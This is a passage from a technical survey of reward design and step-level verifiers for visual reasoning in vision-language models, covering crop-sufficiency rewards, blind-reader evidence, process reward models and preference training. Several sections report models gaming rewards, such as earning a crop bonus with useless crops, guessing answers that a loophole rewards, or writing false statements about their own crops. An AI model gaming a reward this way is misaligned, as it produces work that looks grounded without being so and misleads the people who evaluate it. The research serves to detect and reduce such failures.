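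The trained model can also write a wrong sentence about a correct box. In one failure that Peh and colleagues describe, the model located a sofa and a monitor correctly but confused "behind" with "to the right of". In another, it called the sofa the object furthest from the viewer and then concluded that it was the nearest. TreeVGR made a similar error on a question about which of ten hand straps in a bus was closest to a girl's head. It wrote boxes for the straps, stated that the girl's head was "the closest among them" and chose an option that did not follow from anything it had written. An overlap reward gives full credit for the boxes in such a response if they are in the right place.

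In an appendix to their study of the cite gap, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report that they tried rewards for grounding, for the necessity of each step and for the order of the steps, and found no clear benefit from any of them.

This is weak evidence that such rewards do not work, because the researchers used few seeds (training runs that differ only in their random choices). If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing three runs with a reward to three without it has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points, and could easily miss a real gain of 2 points. The same caution applies to positive results from a single run, such as the differences of less than a point between some versions of H-GRPO.

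## Rewarding evidence that is enough to answer the question

An overlap reward needs a correct box for every training question. Liu and colleagues devised a reward that needs only the question and its answer. A judge model receives the crops without the rest of the image, and the rollout earns the reward if the judge can answer correctly from them. They designed it to replace an earlier kind of reward that a model could earn with useless crops.

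### How models come to request useless crops

A model that has just learned to crop often answers better without cropping, so rewarding only right answers teaches it to stop. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained for accuracy alone drifted toward purely textual reasoning. To counter this tendency, *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) adds a bonus for using crops. Despite the bonus, crop use fell for the first 50 training steps and then stayed level for about 150 more. The model began to benefit from its crops only after about 200 steps.

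Liu and colleagues argue that such a bonus creates a new problem because it rewards any crop, whatever the crop shows. A model can crop a patch of bare wall, receive the bonus and base its answer on its own text. They suspect that this happens mostly early in training, when the model still reads crops badly, and that the habit of ignoring them then persists.

### Relevance and sufficiency

To measure the problem, they defined two scores for the crops in a response:

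relevance = 1 if the judge finds that the crops support the model's answer, otherwise 0

sufficiency = 1 if the judge reaches the correct answer from the crops alone, otherwise 0

For sufficiency, the judge receives the question, the crops and their coordinates, and may reply "I don't know". The coordinates matter for questions about position because the judge can use them to work out which of two separately cropped objects is further left.

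Relevance depends on the answer that the model gave, and sufficiency depends on the correct answer. Suppose the question is what color the mug on the right is, and the mug is red. A reliable judge would give these scores:

| Crop shows | Model's answer | Relevance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red mug on the right | Red | 1 | 1 |
| The red mug on the right | Blue | 0 | 1 |
| A blue mug elsewhere | Blue | 1 | 0 |
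| A bare wall | Red | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o judged each case five times, and the majority verdict was final. On V* Bench, these verdicts matched human labels in 90 percent of cases for relevance and 91 percent for sufficiency. On samples from HR-Bench, they matched in 86 to 88 percent of cases.

### The reward for small, sufficient crops

Requiring sufficiency alone would favor large crops, since the whole image contains all the evidence there is. The reward therefore also depends on size. Let tᵢ be the number of visual tokens that the crops in rollout i add to the context, and t̄ the average over the group of rollouts:

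r_size = t̄ / tᵢ, limited to a maximum of 2

R = r_answer + r_format + 0.5 × r_suff × r_size

Here r_suff is the sufficiency score, which a cheaper judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, assigns during training. The table shows three rollouts whose crops have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, with an average of 200. The smallest crop is insufficient because it cuts off part of the object. All three rollouts give the right answer in the required format, so only the last part of the reward differs.

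| Tokens | Sufficient | r_size | 0.5 × r_suff × r_size | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 2.00 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | +1.07 |
| 300 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.27 |

The formula multiplies the two terms, so a small crop earns no reward unless it is also sufficient. If the formula added them, a model could earn reward for tiny crops that show nothing relevant. Comparing crop sizes within the group also adjusts the standard to each question, because a large object requires a large crop in every rollout.

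The answer and the crop still earn points separately. If the 100-token crop had been sufficient, it would have added a full point even with a wrong answer.

Unlike an IoU reward, this one gives full credit to a single crop that covers two overlapping objects. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two rewards for tasks that require precise boxes. They call their method SCCM, after the sufficient-component cause model, which describes a cause as a minimal set of conditions that is enough to produce an effect.

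### Better crops, mainly of single objects

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this reward and compared it with Pixel-Reasoner, which has the same base model. The scores are percentages and cover only questions where the model requested a crop.

| Questions | Relevance, Pixel-Reasoner | Relevance, SCCM | Sufficiency, Pixel-Reasoner | Sufficiency, SCCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, all | 26.23 | 61.26 | 40.98 | 75.92 |
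| V* Bench, one object | 35.13 | 82.61 | 45.04 | 89.56 |
| V* Bench, several objects | 12.50 | 28.95 | 34.72 | 55.26 |
| HR-Bench 4K, one object | 38.86 | 50.76 | 48.44 | 70.45 |
| HR-Bench 4K, several objects | 24.69 | 24.24 | 33.33 | 32.32 |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 27.55 | 40.77 | 40.56 | 65.01 |
| HR-Bench 8K, several objects | 15.22 | 17.78 | 26.27 | 24.17 |

Some of the gain in sufficiency is expected because training rewarded almost the same quantity that the test measures. Human annotators confirmed most of the gain: across all of V* Bench, they found sufficient crops in 43.72 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's responses and 71.73 percent of SCCM's. A version of SCCM trained on Pixel-Reasoner's questions instead of DeepEyes' reached nearly the same sufficiency (75.13 percent), so the choice of training questions does not explain the gain.

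The results are weaker for questions about several objects. On HR-Bench, sufficiency fell slightly. On V* Bench, it rose by 20.5 points according to the judge, but by only 7.6 points, from 30.55 to 38.16 percent, according to the annotators' labels. One likely reason is that SCCM makes a single crop per question on V* Bench, covering 4.3 percent of the image on average. A crop that small cannot show two objects at opposite ends of a photograph, and the size term discourages both a larger crop and a second one.

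### Training with other rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained versions with other rewards from the same starting point. Scores are percentages on V* Bench. Area is the combined area of all crops in a response, as a share of the image.

| Reward | Relevance | Sufficiency | Cropped area | Crops per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20.00 | 28.82 | 14.9 | 1.43 |
| Bonus for using crops | 3.70 | 7.94 | 8.4 | 0.99 |
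| SCCM | 61.26 | 75.92 | 4.3 | 1.00 |
| SCCM without the size term | 25.65 | 58.11 | 199.2 | 2.00 |

With the bonus for using crops, the model requested one crop for almost every question, but the judge found enough evidence in only one response in thirteen. The researchers had predicted this failure. Such a bonus doesn't always lead to it, since the released Pixel-Reasoner was trained with one and reached 40.98 percent. SCCM's training lasted 80 iterations. If the comparison run was equally short, it may have ended before crops began to help, although an iteration in one paper may not equal a step in the other.

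Without the size term, the model requested the entire image twice. Its sufficiency on V* Bench was only 58.11 percent, even though two copies of the whole image contain all the evidence. The judge apparently could not make out the small objects, so sufficiency depends on what a particular judge can read from the crops as well as what they contain. On HR-Bench 4K, whole-image crops were sufficient for 61.25 percent of the questions about several objects, almost twice SCCM's 32.32 percent. The size term keeps the model from simply requesting the whole image, but it lowers sufficiency when the evidence is spread out.

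### Little change in accuracy or dependence

Better crops did not reliably lead to more accurate answers. Over all questions, including those answered without a crop, SCCM scored 91.10 percent on V* Bench, compared with 85.86 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. On HR-Bench 4K and 8K, it led by only 0.75 and 1.38 points. Across several models and question types, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and either score. DeepEyes, for example, answered 70.75 percent of the HR-Bench 8K questions correctly, although its crops were sufficient for only 25.84 percent of them.

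They also repeated their crop-swapping test on SCCM, whose accuracy on V* Bench fell by 3.66 points, or seven questions out of 191. The p-value of 0.0156 implies that no answer went from wrong to right. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner had each lost less than 2 points, so SCCM's answers probably depend somewhat more on the crops. On HR-Bench 4K and 8K, the losses were 0.63 and 1.66 points, which could be due to chance. Corrupting the text instead lowered SCCM's accuracy on V* Bench by 17.80 points.

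About 145 of the 191 responses contained sufficient crops, but removing the crops changed only seven answers. The crops were not necessarily useless, because SCCM could still use the full image and its own text, as in the earlier test. The reward more than doubled relevance and nearly doubled sufficiency, but the final answers did not depend much on the crops.

### Evidence written for a blind reader

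The evidence can also be text. In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe what in the image is relevant to the question, without answering it. A text-only language model, which they call a blind reader, then tries to answer the question using only the description. This method, visual evidence pre-alignment (VEPA), adds a training stage between pretraining on captioned images and training on questions and answers.

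With v for the image, q for the question, e for the description and a for the answer, the idea is to split the task in two:

P(a | v, q) = Σₑ P(a | e, q) × P(e | v, q)

The VLM supplies the second factor by describing the image, and the reader supplies the first by answering. The equation holds only if the image affects the answer through the description alone. The blind reader meets this condition, but a VLM that answers the question itself may not, because it still has the image in its context.

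A good description should meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that, once the reader has the description, the image would add little:

P(a | v, q) ≈ P(a | e, q)

Visual dependence means that the description has to change with the image. For two images v₁ and v₂ that call for different answers to the same question,

P(e | v₁, q) ≠ P(e | v₂, q)

and similarly for two questions about the same image. This rules out descriptions that the model could write without looking, such as a stock account of what a kitchen usually contains.

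The reward is a product of three terms:

R = s × h × γ

Here s is 1 if the reader answers correctly and 0 if not. The term h is 0 if the reader reports that the description merely gives the answer away, and 1 otherwise. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the reward for repetitive text.

The paper's appendix describes a different scheme, with +1 for a correct answer based on visual evidence, −1 for giving the answer away and −0.5 for repetition. Suppose a GRPO group has four descriptions, of which one is good, one gives the answer away and two are insufficient. With the product, the good one has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. With the appendix's scheme, if an insufficient description scores 0, the advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so training discourages only the description that gives the answer away.

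Neither version tests visual dependence directly. The researchers instead favored training questions whose answers cannot be inferred from the wording. The reader also cannot check a description against the image. A description that mistakes the red bowl for the third mug would still earn full reward, because the reader would answer "three".

The rule against giving the answer away has an exception for a description that "states a visual fact that happens to be the answer". Without this exception, no permitted description could help with a question such as "What color is the mug?" But the exception also lets a model guess "red", write "the mug is red" and receive the reward whenever the guess is right.

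### Results of the written-evidence method

Liu, Leng and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with 5,000 questions. After training, the blind reader used the model's descriptions to answer 44.27 percent of the questions in MMStar, a general benchmark, up from 42.53 percent. On POPE, the figure rose from 78.05 to 79.25 percent. The descriptions also became 7 percent shorter on MMStar and 21 percent shorter on POPE, so the gains did not come from writing more. The POPE gain held when the reader was GPT-5 nano, which was not used in training, so the model had not just adapted to one reader.

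The next test compared ordinary training on 20,000 questions with the same training after a VEPA stage. It scored the models' answers to questions about images, without a blind reader. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Source of the 20,000 questions | Without VEPA | With VEPA |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 57.38 | 61.14 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 64.82 | 65.65 |
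| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 57.68 | 58.19 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 58.67 | 60.25 |
| All four | 64.69 | 65.34 |

VEPA helped most when the later training was narrow. Much of the large gain in the first row came from ChartQA (7.1 points) and TextVQA (4.1 points). The paper counts these as transfer to new domains because the later training did not cover them, but the VEPA stage used questions from both collections. Such exposure does not explain the 6.9-point gain on A-OKVQA, which recurred in three repeated runs. The comparison does not include a model given ordinary training on the same 5,000 questions, so the benefit of writing evidence cannot be separated from the benefit of extra training.

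The researchers also corrupted the images to test whether the models relied on them. With clean charts, the VEPA model scored 7.1 points higher on ChartQA than the model without VEPA. With partly noisy charts, the lead shrank to about one point, as expected if the extra accuracy came from reading the charts. Multiplying the reported accuracies by the shares retained gives about 40 percent with VEPA and 39 percent without it. On GQA, both models kept over half of their accuracy when the image was pure noise, so VEPA did little to reduce guessing there. These tests show that the models depend on the image as a whole, but not that their answers depend on any description they write.

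### Enough for the judge, unused by the model

SCCM and VEPA both rely on the assumption that a model will use evidence if a judge could answer the question from it. But the model gets the same reward even if the judge gets "red" from the crop and the model got it from somewhere else.

Hou and colleagues' CodeV can produce a useful crop without needing it to reach an answer. Its reward resembles SCCM's, but the judge only checks whether a crop contains some useful evidence. The reward improved the crops. CodeV gave a right answer together with a crop that showed a target object on 68.0 percent of V* Bench questions, compared with 49.7 percent for DeepEyes and 34.1 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. The researchers then masked the crops, replaced them with noise or other regions, or removed them, and let the model continue freely. CodeV's reasoning text changed in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but its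 answer changed in only 8 to 10 percent. It often reached the same answer another way, such as by reasoning from text alone.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the model recognizes what the crop shows. They replaced the first crop in each response with one centered on the target. For 87.9 percent of these crops, CodeV wrote that it could not see the target, even though its training had rewarded it for producing such crops. That reward depends only on the question and the crop, so it does not penalize false statements about the crop. SCCM's reward has the same gap, but the study did not test SCCM. Access to crops raised CodeV's accuracy by just 3.0 points on V* Bench and 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K.

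Other models do respond to their crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with a region from elsewhere in the image while six models reasoned. These are the results for four of the models on V* Bench, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with replaced crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 |
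| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 |

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often flagged that the crop did not match their request and issued new requests until they reached the limit. They lost some accuracy because they sometimes never gave an answer. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

The study also measured each crop's contribution, defined as the correct option's lead in probability over the strongest wrong option after the real crop, minus that lead after a replacement crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average contribution was 0.55 when the model was still undecided. But in 64 percent of cases, the correct option already led by more than 0.95 before the model saw the crop, and the crop contributed almost nothing. A sufficiency reward would still give such a crop full credit.

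Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes models to leave crops unused, because a response gets the same reward whether or not it uses its crop. They present this as a hypothesis, since testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. The explanation is also incomplete, because CodeV's training did reward good crops.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. On the benchmark in *VisualNeedle* (2026), where models search for details in crowded scenes, blacking out the crops removed much of the benefit of cropping. With random crops, GPT-5.4 scored 23.67 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.67 percent. Both scores were higher than with no crops but lower than with the crops the models had requested.

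Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the training questions instead of rewarding the crops. During training, they kept a question only if adding the correct crop raised the current model's accuracy by at least a set amount δ:

accuracy(image and correct crop) − accuracy(image alone) ≥ δ

The model cannot do as well on such questions if it ignores the crop. The reward depended on the answer and the format, with a bonus for answering correctly without cropping when the question was easy enough. The resulting model, FaithTWI, correctly judged whether a crop contained the target in 94.5 percent of cases, compared with 55.2 percent for CodeV. Cropping raised FaithTWI's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5 to 77.3 percent.

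The selection of questions explains only part of this. Without the selection and the bonus, accuracy on HR-Bench 8K was 71.9 percent, but the model still judged 91.9 percent of the crops correctly. This ability depended much more on 1,000 worked examples that the model had imitated beforehand, some of which showed how to recover from a crop that misses the target. Without those examples, the model claimed to see the target in 96.3 percent of the crops that did not contain it.

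## Training verifiers that check visual claims step by step

A reward for a sufficient crop gives full credit even if the model then writes something false about the crop. A process reward model (PRM) scores the sentences themselves. Given the image, the question and the reasoning chain up to a given step, it outputs the probability that the step is correct. Unlike a judge model, which works from a prompt, a PRM learns from a large number of labeled steps, so the errors it learns to detect depend on where those labels come from.

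### Ranking answers and rewarding a model

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model with eight billion parameters. It processes a reasoning chain one step at a time and predicts "+" or "−" after each step. A step's score is the probability of "+", and a chain's score is the average of its step scores.

One use of such scores is to have a VLM answer a question several times and keep the highest-scoring response. Using VisualPRM to choose among eight responses per question raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 32.8 to 41.2 percent. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no PRM, gave 38.8 percent.

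Step scores can also be used in training, as part of the reward. *PaLMR* (2026), for example, uses GRPO and adds a perception reward, based on verifiable visual facts, to the usual rewards for answer and format. Scoring errors do more damage in training than in ranking, because ranking only chooses among responses the model has already written, while training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, including any false statements in them.

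A PRM can be good at choosing answers and still be bad at checking steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed this for text-only mathematics in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, where they trained PRMs on labels from three sources. The table's middle column gives the accuracy of the chosen answers in percent, and the last column gives the score for finding the first wrong step in a chain, where 100 is perfect.

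| Source of the labels | Choosing among eight answers | Finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders in the middle and last columns, although the differences in the middle column are small, and a majority vote (66.2 percent) beat all three. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that some responses reach the right answer through flawed steps. Choosing such a response counts as a success for a PRM that scores it highly despite the flaws.

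### Labels from continuations

VisualPRM's labels are of the "continuations" kind. To label a step, Wang, Gao and colleagues had a model continue the chain from that step 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer:

mc = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled)

The step counts as correct if mc is above zero, so one success in 16 is enough. The method needs no human labels beyond the final answers, and it labeled about two million steps.

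Suppose a chain about the shelf of mugs begins "The object in the middle is a red mug", although the object is a bowl. Ten of the 16 continuations count it as a mug and answer "four". The other six list two red mugs on the left and one on the right, leave out the object in the middle and answer "three", which is correct. The false sentence therefore has an mc of 6/16 and gets the label "correct".

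Lucky guesses have the same effect. If a question has four options and each of the 16 continuations ends in a random guess, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99 percent, so any false step in such a chain would almost certainly pass.

A stricter threshold creates the opposite error, because mc is also low for true steps in hard questions. One of the paper's examples asks for the date in a scanned letter. The chain's opening sentence only announces that steps will follow, yet just one of its 16 continuations reached the right answer, so any threshold above 1/16 would label this harmless sentence "incorrect". When Wang, Gao and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.25, the PRM became slightly worse at both choosing answers and checking steps. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the underlying problem is that these labels estimate the completing model's chance of reaching the right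 answer, which is different from the correctness of the step.

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation labels with labels from o4-mini, which judged each step directly. For chains with errors, the two methods agreed only about 20 percent of the time. According to o4-mini, 86 percent of the errors were in perception steps. Most of the data came from abstract puzzles, so the share of perception errors may be lower for other images.

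They also trained PRMs with and without examples of perception errors, then tested them on 2,000 descriptions of puzzles, half of which contained one small planted mistake. The PRMs trained without these examples scored 33.3, the same score they would get by accepting every description, so a PRM evidently does not learn to check perception just by learning to check reasoning. The two PRMs trained with the examples scored 66.8 and 70.3.

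### A false relation with a high score

To test PRMs on realistic chains, Wang, Gao and colleagues built VisualProcessBench. It contains 2,866 solutions to questions from five benchmarks, mostly mathematical, and people labeled each of the 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. Models are scored by macro F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Each F1 combines the share of those steps that the model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Most steps are correct, so without this averaging a model that accepts nearly everything would score well. InternVL2.5-8B, used as a judge, had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 48.0. Guessing gives about 50, and VisualPRM scored 62.0.

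This overall score does not show which errors a PRM misses. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*, therefore took 100 questions from the benchmark and wrote two pairs of steps for each. In the calculation pair, the false version differs from the correct one only in the numerical result. In the relation pair, it differs only in a phrase about how things in the image relate to each other. One question shows a right triangle with a marked angle of 60 degrees. The false calculation states that 20 cos(60°) is 11 instead of 10, and the false relation calls the side next to the angle the side opposite it. VisualPRM scored these four steps as follows:

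| Step | Correct version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.818 | 0.037 |
| Relation | 0.924 | 0.963 |

Over all 100 questions, VisualPRM gave the correct version the higher score in 95 percent of the calculation pairs but only 64 percent of the relation pairs, where guessing would give 50. A PRM can detect the wrong product from the text alone but needs the picture to detect the wrong side. If VisualPRM supplied the reward in training and two rollouts differed only in how they named that side, the false one would get the higher advantage.

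*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist.

### Scenes drawn by a program

Gui and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the continuation labels. Their remedy, RelPRM, starts with training images for which a program can compute whether each statement is true.

The program first picks a task, such as following arrows from one node to another, and then draws a scene that contains the necessary objects. The tasks cover four kinds of relation:

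- position, such as whether one shape is left of another or inside it
- comparison, such as which line is longer
- order, such as which object ranks third
- connections in a graph, such as which node an arrow points to

For every image, the program writes one correct chain and one with a planted error, each in two wordings. It labels each step separately instead of marking everything after the error as false. For example, if a chain misreads a bar in a chart as 7 instead of 5 and then adds 3 to get 10, the perception step is false, but the program can still label the inference step, the addition, as correct.

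The program also varies the difficulty by requiring two to six dependent operations per task and placing one, three or seven distracting objects in the scene. Each scene has an original image, a version with the relevant objects edited, and a version with something irrelevant edited. The training set has 12,000 scenes, which yield 108,000 images and about 1.7 million step labels.

### Learning from a view without distractors

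A label marks a step as true or false but doesn't show the PRM where in the image to look. Gui and colleagues therefore also give the model a second view of the same scene. For the step "A points to B", this view keeps the two nodes and the arrow but masks the distractors. The same model scores the step on both views, and training moves its score on the full image toward its score on the simpler view.

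The simpler view does not guarantee a good judgment, so a gate w decides when to use it. Let y be the verified label ("true" or "false"), P_T(y) the probability that the model gives this label on the masked view, and P_S(y) the probability it gives on the full image:

w = 1 if P_T(y) > 0.5 and P_T(y) > P_S(y), otherwise 0

L_distill = average of w × KL(P_T ‖ P_S)

KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between the two judgments. Suppose a step is false, and the model gives "false" a probability of 0.3 on the full image and 0.9 on the masked view. The gate opens, and the loss is about 0.79. If the probability on the masked view is only 0.4, the gate stays closed, because the loss would train the model toward the wrong verdict. The ordinary label loss applies in both cases.

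On a fixed set of labeled steps, the model judged 87 percent correctly with distractors masked and 85 percent with the relevant objects highlighted instead. Because it still made mistakes with distractors masked, clutter is not the only source of error.

### Scores that follow the evidence

The remaining losses compare the same statement's scores on the original and edited images. The score is the logit z, which the PRM converts to a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 to about 0.88.

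If an edit reverses the truth of the statement, the score should change. For "E is left of R", the program might move R to the other side of E. With z₊ for the picture in which the statement is true and z₋ for the one in which it is false, the loss is

L_change = max(0, m − (z₊ − z₋)), with m = 1

If the logits are 2.0 and 1.6, they differ by only 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero once the logits are at least 1 apart. Logits of 2 and 1 are far enough apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, so the PRM would still accept the false statement. For this reason, training also uses each picture's own label.

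If an edit leaves the statement and all its evidence untouched, the score should stay the same. Writing Δz for the logit on the edited picture minus the logit on the original, the loss is

L_irrelevant = SmoothL1(Δz)

SmoothL1 is a penalty that grows slowly for small differences and steadily for larger ones. Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the step. For example, moving R does not affect "C points to D" but affects "E is left of R".

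If two sentences mean the same, their scores should respond alike to an edit that reverses their truth:

L_paraphrase = SmoothL1(Δz₁ − Δz₂)

For example, moving R might lower the logit of "E is left of R" by 3 and the logit of "R is right of E" by only 1. The loss penalizes the difference of 2. A PRM that gave every step the same score would satisfy both this loss and the one for irrelevant edits, so both losses need the labels and L_change to work.

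The total adds these terms to the ordinary loss for the labels, L_label:

L = L_label + 0.1 L_distill + 0.1 L_change + 0.05 L_irrelevant + 0.05 L_paraphrase

L_change resembles the tests of evidence dependence, but it applies to the PRM instead of the model that answers. It trains the PRM so that its verdict depends on the relevant part of the image. A high score from RelPRM is still only evidence that the image supports the step, not that the answer depends on it.

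### What each part contributes

Gui and colleagues produced RelPRM by training VisualPRM further on their scenes, mixed with a smaller amount of VisualPRM's original data. On the 100 paired questions, RelPRM preferred the correct relation in 82 percent of pairs, up from 64, and the correct calculation in 97 percent, up from 95. In the triangle example, the false relation now scored 0.426 and the correct one 0.943.

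The paper does not report how many relation pairs improved or got worse between VisualPRM and RelPRM. VisualPRM ranked 36 pairs wrongly and RelPRM 18, so at most 36 improved and 18 got worse. Those maximums give the lowest possible McNemar's statistic, (36 − 18)²/54 = 6, which is still above the 3.84 needed for significance. The gain of two calculation pairs could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the method. RelProcessBench is a test set of 2,700 new scenes from the same program. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true steps and the accuracy on false steps.

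| Training | VisualProcessBench | RelProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM, no further training | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Checked labels only | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| Labels and the three losses for edits | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| Labels and the masked view | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| RelPRM, with everything | 66.2 | 68.4 |

The checked labels account for about two thirds of the gain on the program's own scenes, but less than a third on VisualProcessBench. The masked view and the losses for edits therefore seem to matter more for transfer to other images. Among those losses, L_change helped most, while removing L_paraphrase lowered the scores by only 0.1 and 0.2 points, which may be noise.

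RelPRM was only slightly better than VisualPRM at choosing answers. With eight responses per question from InternVL2.5-8B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 42.7 percent with RelPRM and 41.2 percent with VisualPRM. The paper does not test RelPRM as a reward in training, where its better judgment of relations might matter more.

The 4.2-point gain on VisualProcessBench is less certain than the result of the paired test. Gui and colleagues appear to have taken VisualPRM's score of 62.0 from the VisualPRM paper, since the scores on all five parts of the benchmark match. They count a step as correct if RelPRM scores it above 0.8, but the VisualPRM paper doesn't give its cutoff. This matters because a better cutoff alone can raise the F1.

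Other scores on this benchmark also depend on the setup. GPT-4o-mini scores 57.9 in the VisualPRM paper but 53.6 in the paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, a difference as large as RelPRM's gain. This makes it hard to rank RelPRM against two PRMs with higher reported scores. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.2 for a PRM trained to reason before it gives a score.

The other, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, scored 67.5. Their method has the answering model list the visual claim behind each step, and it compares these claims with facts that a separate model extracts from the image. The match gives a reliability r between 0 and 1. For steps that depend on the image, the program multiplies the score R, which runs from −1 to 1, by a factor α that is close to 0 when r is low:

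R_final = α(r) × R

Unreliable claims thus pull a score toward zero, which affects the ranking of answers. But VisualProcessBench uses a cutoff of zero, and α is always positive, so it cannot turn an accepted step into a rejected one there. The improvement on that benchmark must come from something else, probably the extracted facts, which the PRM also receives as input. Without them, the score fell from 67.5 to 62.1.

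### The limits of drawn scenes

RelPRM's training scenes contain simple shapes, charts and arrows, and the sentences about them follow a fixed grammar. RelProcessBench tests new scenes, new wordings and new combinations of operations separately. RelPRM scored lowest on new wordings, at 64.2, compared with 70.9 on new scenes with familiar wordings. People describe relations in far more ways than a fixed grammar can generate, so the score on natural text may be even lower.

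RelPRM also does worse on difficult scenes, scoring 70.3 on the easiest third of the difficulty scale and 65.8 on the hardest. Training on the labels alone gave 68.2 and 60.8, so the extra losses help most on hard scenes but do not close the gap. RelPRM's overall score of 68.4 means that it misjudges almost a third of steps, averaged over true and false ones, even though the pictures come from the same program that produced its training data.

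The method covers relations, but perception steps can make other kinds of claims. Telling a bowl from a mug, or deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray is a fracture, requires recognition, which a verifier can't practice on squares and arrows drawn by a program. VisualProcessBench consists largely of mathematical diagrams, so the results give little indication of how well RelPRM would judge a description of a photograph.

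### Comparing whole rationales

*Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Rationale Calibration (SRC), which works with ordinary questions and answers, including questions about photographs, and does not need scenes with known facts. SRC compares complete responses, each with a reasoning chain (the "rationale") and an answer, and trains the VLM to prefer the better one. "Calibration" here means adjusting what the model writes.

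SRC first teaches the VLM to write a rationale before each answer. A larger VLM, given the correct answers, writes about 20,000 examples for the smaller one to imitate. The smaller VLM then generates several responses to each of 12,000 questions, and SRC keeps up to six per question that differ clearly from one another.

Next, a scoring model compares the responses in pairs. It gives each pair a score from −5 to 5, where a positive number means that the first response is better. Wu and colleagues found that the order of the two responses affects the score, so the model scores each pair in both orders. With s(i, j) for the score when response i comes first, the total for response i is

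wᵢ = Σⱼ [s(i, j) − s(j, i)]

The subtraction cancels a constant preference for the first position. If response i should score 2 points higher than response j but the scorer always adds 1 point for coming first, the scores are 3 with i first and −1 with j first, a difference of 4. Without the bias, they would be 2 and −2, which also differ by 4.

The method converts this total and the probability that the VLM itself assigned to the response into ranks, then combines them. The paper assigns rank 1 to the best response but then selects the response with the highest combined rank as the preferred one. Taken literally, this would select the worst response, so the actual program presumably reverses either the ranking or the selection.

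The final stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the VLM on the best response y_w and the worst response y_l to each question:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w) / π_old(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_old(y_l)])

Here π is the probability of a response under the model in training, π_old is its probability before this round, β is a scaling factor, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The improved model then generates new responses for another round.

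DPO applies this preference to the whole response. If the best of six responses calls the bowl a mug and the others contain worse mistakes, training makes the incorrect sentence more likely along with the rest. A PRM could give that sentence its own low score.

SRC raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar from 32.1 to 38.9 percent and that of LLaVA-Next-8B from 42.6 to 47.6 percent. For LLaVA-1.5, the initial training in writing rationales accounts for 2.6 of the 6.8 points gained. Like MMStar, the other benchmarks mostly score answers. The paper does not measure how often the sentences in the rationales are true before and after training, so the gains do not show that the images support the rationales any better.

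### How much depends on the scorer

The scoring model, R-Scorer, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 21,000 hand-filtered scores from GPT-4o, so it probably shares many of GPT-4o's preferences. In a comparison by human raters, R-Scorer won 57.6 percent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 and 42.0 percent against GPT-4o.

R-Scorer receives only text, not the image. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer, the two responses and a set of factual checks. To produce these checks, a language model writes three questions about visual details in each response, and the VLM being trained answers them. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's percent accuracy on MMStar after one round with different scorers.

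| Scorer | Overall | Fine-grained perception |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the first round) | 34.7 | 26.0 |
| R-Scorer without factual checks | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| R-Scorer | 36.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-70B | 36.3 | 32.0 |
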